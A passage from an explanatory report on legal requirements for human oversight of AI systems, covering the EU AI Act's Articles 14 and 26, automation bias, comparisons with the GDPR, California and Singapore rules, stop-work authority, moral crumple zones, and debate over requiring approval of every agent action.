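Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, sets out what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate."

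The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Someone overseeing the credit agent, for instance, might need to know that it is less accurate for customers with few past orders. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias that the Act names.

The next clause covers the power to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. If the agent refuses instalments to a customer whose records don't yet show that an old debt has been paid, the person in charge must be able to grant them anyway. But reversing an output doesn't always undo its effects, for example if the agent wrongly accepted a customer and the goods have already been shipped.

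Finally, the person must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article doesn't define a safe state, set a time limit for reaching one or specify who may restart the system. A button that stopped the agent but left 50 refusal letters in a queue would seem not to meet the requirement. No court has had to decide this, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

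Article 14 therefore covers two of the retailer's four decisions: halting a run and rejecting its results. It doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action beforehand, and it doesn't address whether to resume or abandon halted work.

The exception on prior approval concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking someone out of a crowd by their face. Suppose a stadium lawfully uses cameras to spot banned fans. Before staff turn anyone away because of a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm the match. "Separately" probably means that neither should see the other's answer first.

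This requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a false match can get someone arrested or refused entry, so the exemption can remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm.

### The people assigned to oversight

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This would exclude a clerk who understands the credit agent but needs a manager's permission to overrule it, or a manager who has never learned how it works.

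Under Article 26, a deployer must also suspend a high-risk system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious risk. So the retailer would sometimes have a duty to stop the credit agent, as well as the ability.

In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly who the human overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. The first complaint is only partly fair, because the Act deliberately leaves the choice to the deployer, which knows its own staff. But McClune also describes companies that dismissed experienced employees and then hired them back as contractors to supervise the software that had replaced them. These contractors may be highly competent, but they may find it hard to tell the company to stop because they depend on it for income.

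### Dates and unfinished guidance

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026, postponed both. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as the credit agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

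The delay happened partly because companies lacked the guidance they needed to comply. Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission missed its own February deadline, and that more than 110 European businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They still appear to be a draft, and Duball reported at the time that it wasn't clear when the Commission would finalise them. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

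The draft also contains little about how to carry out oversight, because it covers only which systems are high-risk. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for those systems and on the duties of providers and deployers.

Technical standards are late too. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published. The one on human oversight was still in development when Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), referred to it in a guide for companies. For now, a retailer has to design its oversight from the text of the law and non-binding advice.

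### Aware of the bias, but still biased

Article 14 requires providers to enable people to remain aware of automation bias, which isn't the same as requiring providers to reduce it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify. The company that sells the credit agent might add a line to the screen such as "You may be relying too much on this system" and do nothing more.

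The experiments described earlier give little reason to think this would be enough. Wrong advice misled doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically, and programmers missed most silent defects despite a warning. Neither experiment had a comparison group without the training or the warning, so these measures may have helped somewhat, but they didn't solve the problem.

The clause also applies to the provider, which has less influence over the bias than the deployer. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the bias arises among the deployer's staff. Their workload, training, tiredness and accountability all affect it, and these depend largely on the deployer. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

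Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law can be read more strictly. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they say a provider has to find out whether its measures work, and a deployer's duty to provide training and support should include dealing with automation bias. This reading is sensible and makes the law more useful, but a company facing a fine could reply that if legislators had wanted to require less bias, they could have written that instead of "remain aware."

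Proving a violation would also be difficult. One wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias, because a careful person can make the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine records such as decision timestamps. If a manager had confirmed 200 credit refusals in ten minutes, or one every three seconds, an expert would have a strong case for automation bias.

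Often nobody can be sure what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which the provider considers a system fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. That fails the provider's test, but a supervisor might still judge the selection fair, and inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. It would be hard to show that a supervisor who accepted the list had relied too much on the software.

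Their remedy is to have the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold deployers responsible as well as providers. They mention testing each oversight arrangement for bias as a possible gold standard, but doubt that legislators would want to require anything so costly. Planting cases with known answers among the real ones may be a cheaper way to test for bias. It also avoids both problems of proof, since the right answer is settled beforehand and testers can plant as many cases as they need.

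A stricter duty could make people distrust the software too much. A provider worried about fines might design its screen to cast doubt on every result, and staff would then overrule good decisions too. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias alone may reflect a preference for human mistakes over machine control. That preference is harder to defend when the mistake does harm, such as denying a customer credit that the software had rightly approved.

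### Other tests of real human involvement

Other laws have to distinguish a person who makes a decision from one who merely signs it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Exceptions include cases where the person affected consents or a contract makes the decision necessary. Under official guidance from 2018, a company can't avoid the article by adding token human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

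The Court of Justice went further in the 2023 SCHUFA case, in which a German credit agency calculated a score and a bank then decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank's decision relied heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this can be true even if someone at the bank has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The retailer could be in that position if a trained manager had full authority over the credit agent but almost always followed its score.

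Courts have also looked at what human reviewers actually did. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making set three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these conditions is not met, the technology counts as replacing the human. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare, and businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

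Singapore's 2026 framework, described earlier, is voluntary guidance written specifically for agents.

| Rule | What counts as real involvement | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person, not the software's output, has the decisive influence | The restriction on automated decisions doesn't apply |
| California's regulations | A person understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | The rules on automated decisions don't apply |
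| EU AI Act | Competent, trained people with authority can oversee the system effectively | The company meets one of its duties, but the system is still high-risk |
| Singapore's framework | People approve important steps, and the organisation audits whether this works | The organisation is following good practice |

A manager who spends ten minutes on each credit case, reads the customer's whole file and agrees with the agent 99% of the time would pass California's test. The outcome under the GDPR is less certain, because a court might ask whether the score effectively determined the decision.

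Under the GDPR and California's regulations, a company can avoid obligations by involving a person, which gives it an incentive to exaggerate what that person does. The AI Act doesn't create this incentive because involving a person doesn't change the classification.

### Three parties with different switches

Even if the law requires someone to have authority over a system, several parties may be able to stop it. In the refund run, the worker using the agent, the retailer and the model's supplier each control something different.

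| Party | What it controls | What that control can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | The stop button in the agent's app | Whether the run may start again |
| Retailer | Payment credentials, approval rules and staff roles | Whether the model remains available |
| Vendor | Access to the model and the default safety rules | Whether a customer is owed a refund |

Any of the three can stop the run. If the vendor withdraws its model after 150 refunds, the run ends, but the other customers are still owed their money, and the retailer has to decide whether to pay them by hand or wait.

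For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider to make oversight possible and the deployer to give particular people the authority to exercise it. Article 14 gives no power to an employee who wasn't assigned to oversight, even one who is the first to notice a fault, so the employer has to grant that power.

The law is less clear about who is to blame when oversight fails. AESIA's guide places final responsibility on people at both the provider and the organisation using the system. Laux and Ruschemeier find it unclear how to distinguish a provider's breach of duty from a deployer's. If the credit agent's screen hides the evidence and the manager is too busy to look for it, each company can blame the other. A contract can settle who pays for a mistake, but it would be more useful to agree beforehand who may use each switch and who decides what happens next.

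### Stop-work authority

Some industries deal with part of this problem by letting anyone stop the work, which is called stop-work authority. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, US regulators required it for offshore oil and gas operations. Everyone working at a facility must have the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must do so at once, and the person in charge must make sure the work stops in an orderly and safe way. Work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" at the facility decides the danger is over.

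At the retailer, any customer-service worker could stop the refund run, but only the finance manager could restart it.

The offshore rule is meant for risks of death, serious injury or major environmental harm, so a retailer would need a lower threshold for stopping. If the run issues 40 refunds a minute and a quarter are wrong, it loses $500 a minute. If finding the manager takes five minutes, an immediate stop saves $2,500. If a needless stop costs $100 in delay and staff time, this suggests the worker should stop the run whenever the chance that something is wrong exceeds about 4%.

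People with formal authority to stop work won't necessarily use it. McClune argues that workplaces penalise the person who overrides the system. For example, if the retailer judges its staff by how many refunds they complete, anyone who calls a halt looks less productive. For staff to use their authority, the retailer would have to accept some needless stops without blaming anyone for them.

### The moral crumple zone

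People with formal authority over a system can also be blamed for its failures. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technological system, even if they had little control over what happened.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators. A dashboard that showed "cancellation sent" could mislead the retailer's manager in the same way.

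AESIA's guide gives accountability as one reason for always keeping a human involved, which is what worries Elish. In the guide's example, an insulin pump with a physical fault misreads a patient's blood and proposes the wrong dose, and no doctor checks it. Adding a doctor would make the patient safer only if the doctor could discover the fault. A doctor who saw only the same false reading could be blamed for the dose without making the patient any safer.

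The idea doesn't excuse every operator. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was distracted by a phone. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for failing to address its drivers' complacency. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company. The driver had plainly neglected the job, but Uber had given one person the tedious task of watching a car that usually drove itself, and inattention was a predictable result.

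A person's responsibility should depend on whether they had the information, time and power to prevent the harm. A finance manager who ignored a delivery record on the screen is more responsible than one who saw only the agent's assurance that an order was a duplicate. Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on companies, which helps the manager, but an employer can still blame the manager internally.

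### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and challenges the requirement for human oversight. Some of the policies prohibit fully automated decisions, some stress that officials can overrule the software, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can defend a dubious system by pointing to the official who signs off its decisions, without having to show that the system should be in use.

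Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal before the agency could go ahead.

One reply is that oversight does more than catch errors. Someone who is refused a benefit may want a human to hear their side and explain the decision, even if that human is no more accurate than the software. This is a good argument for a right of appeal, but a weaker one for requiring an official to approve every decision beforehand, because the applicant never meets that official.

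Another reply is that bad oversight can be improved. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that overseers have human weaknesses and suggests limiting their power as democracies limit the power of officials, through measures such as fixed terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. This is only a proposal, and Green could fairly ask for evidence that it works before any agency relies on it.

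Green's first objection has held up well. In the experiments described earlier, reviewers often missed serious errors, although the results varied greatly with the task and the reviewers' expertise. The second objection is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have abandoned if it couldn't have pointed to a human reviewer. The AI Act meets Green's demands only in part. It requires effective oversight, but it doesn't explicitly require evidence from tests with people, and it gives the public no vote on whether to use a system.

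Unlike people dealing with a government, a company's customers can often go elsewhere, so public review of a retailer's refund agent would be excessive. But companies and governments should both have evidence that their human review works. If the retailer tells its auditors that a manager reviews every large refund, it should also be able to tell them how many bad ones the manager catches.

### Whether to require approval of every action

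Anthropic objects to oversight rules that prescribe particular ways of working, such as requiring a person to approve every action. It argues that these rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Its main evidence is that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often.

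Anthropic also estimated how often people were involved when other developers' agents used its models. It found signs of a person in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Supporters of mandates could read the figures as a warning, since people seem least involved in the work that is hardest to follow. The figures aren't enough to choose between these readings, because a complex task isn't necessarily a dangerous one. They are also probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected a person where there was none.

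The case for a mandate is strongest when an action is irreversible and harms someone other than the user. A programmer watching an agent can often undo a bad edit and has a strong incentive to, but when an agent wrongly rejects a customer's credit application, the customer isn't watching and can't interrupt it. Anthropic acknowledges that supervision may develop differently outside software development. It also sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

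Mandates are also easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether the software waits for approval before each payment. Checking whether a manager is "in a position to intervene" takes more judgement, and companies can argue about it for years. But an inspector who finds 380 recorded approvals still doesn't know whether anyone read the requests. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and each of those approvals would have satisfied a rule requiring approval.

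None of the laws compared here requires a person to approve every action an agent takes. The AI Act's two-person check comes closest, but it covers only one use, in which a mistake can seriously harm someone who never chose to use the system. Lawmakers could extend that approach to a short list of other irreversible actions and require companies to test how many planted errors their reviewers catch. The test would resolve much of Anthropic's objection, because a company whose reviewers approved every request without checking it would fail.
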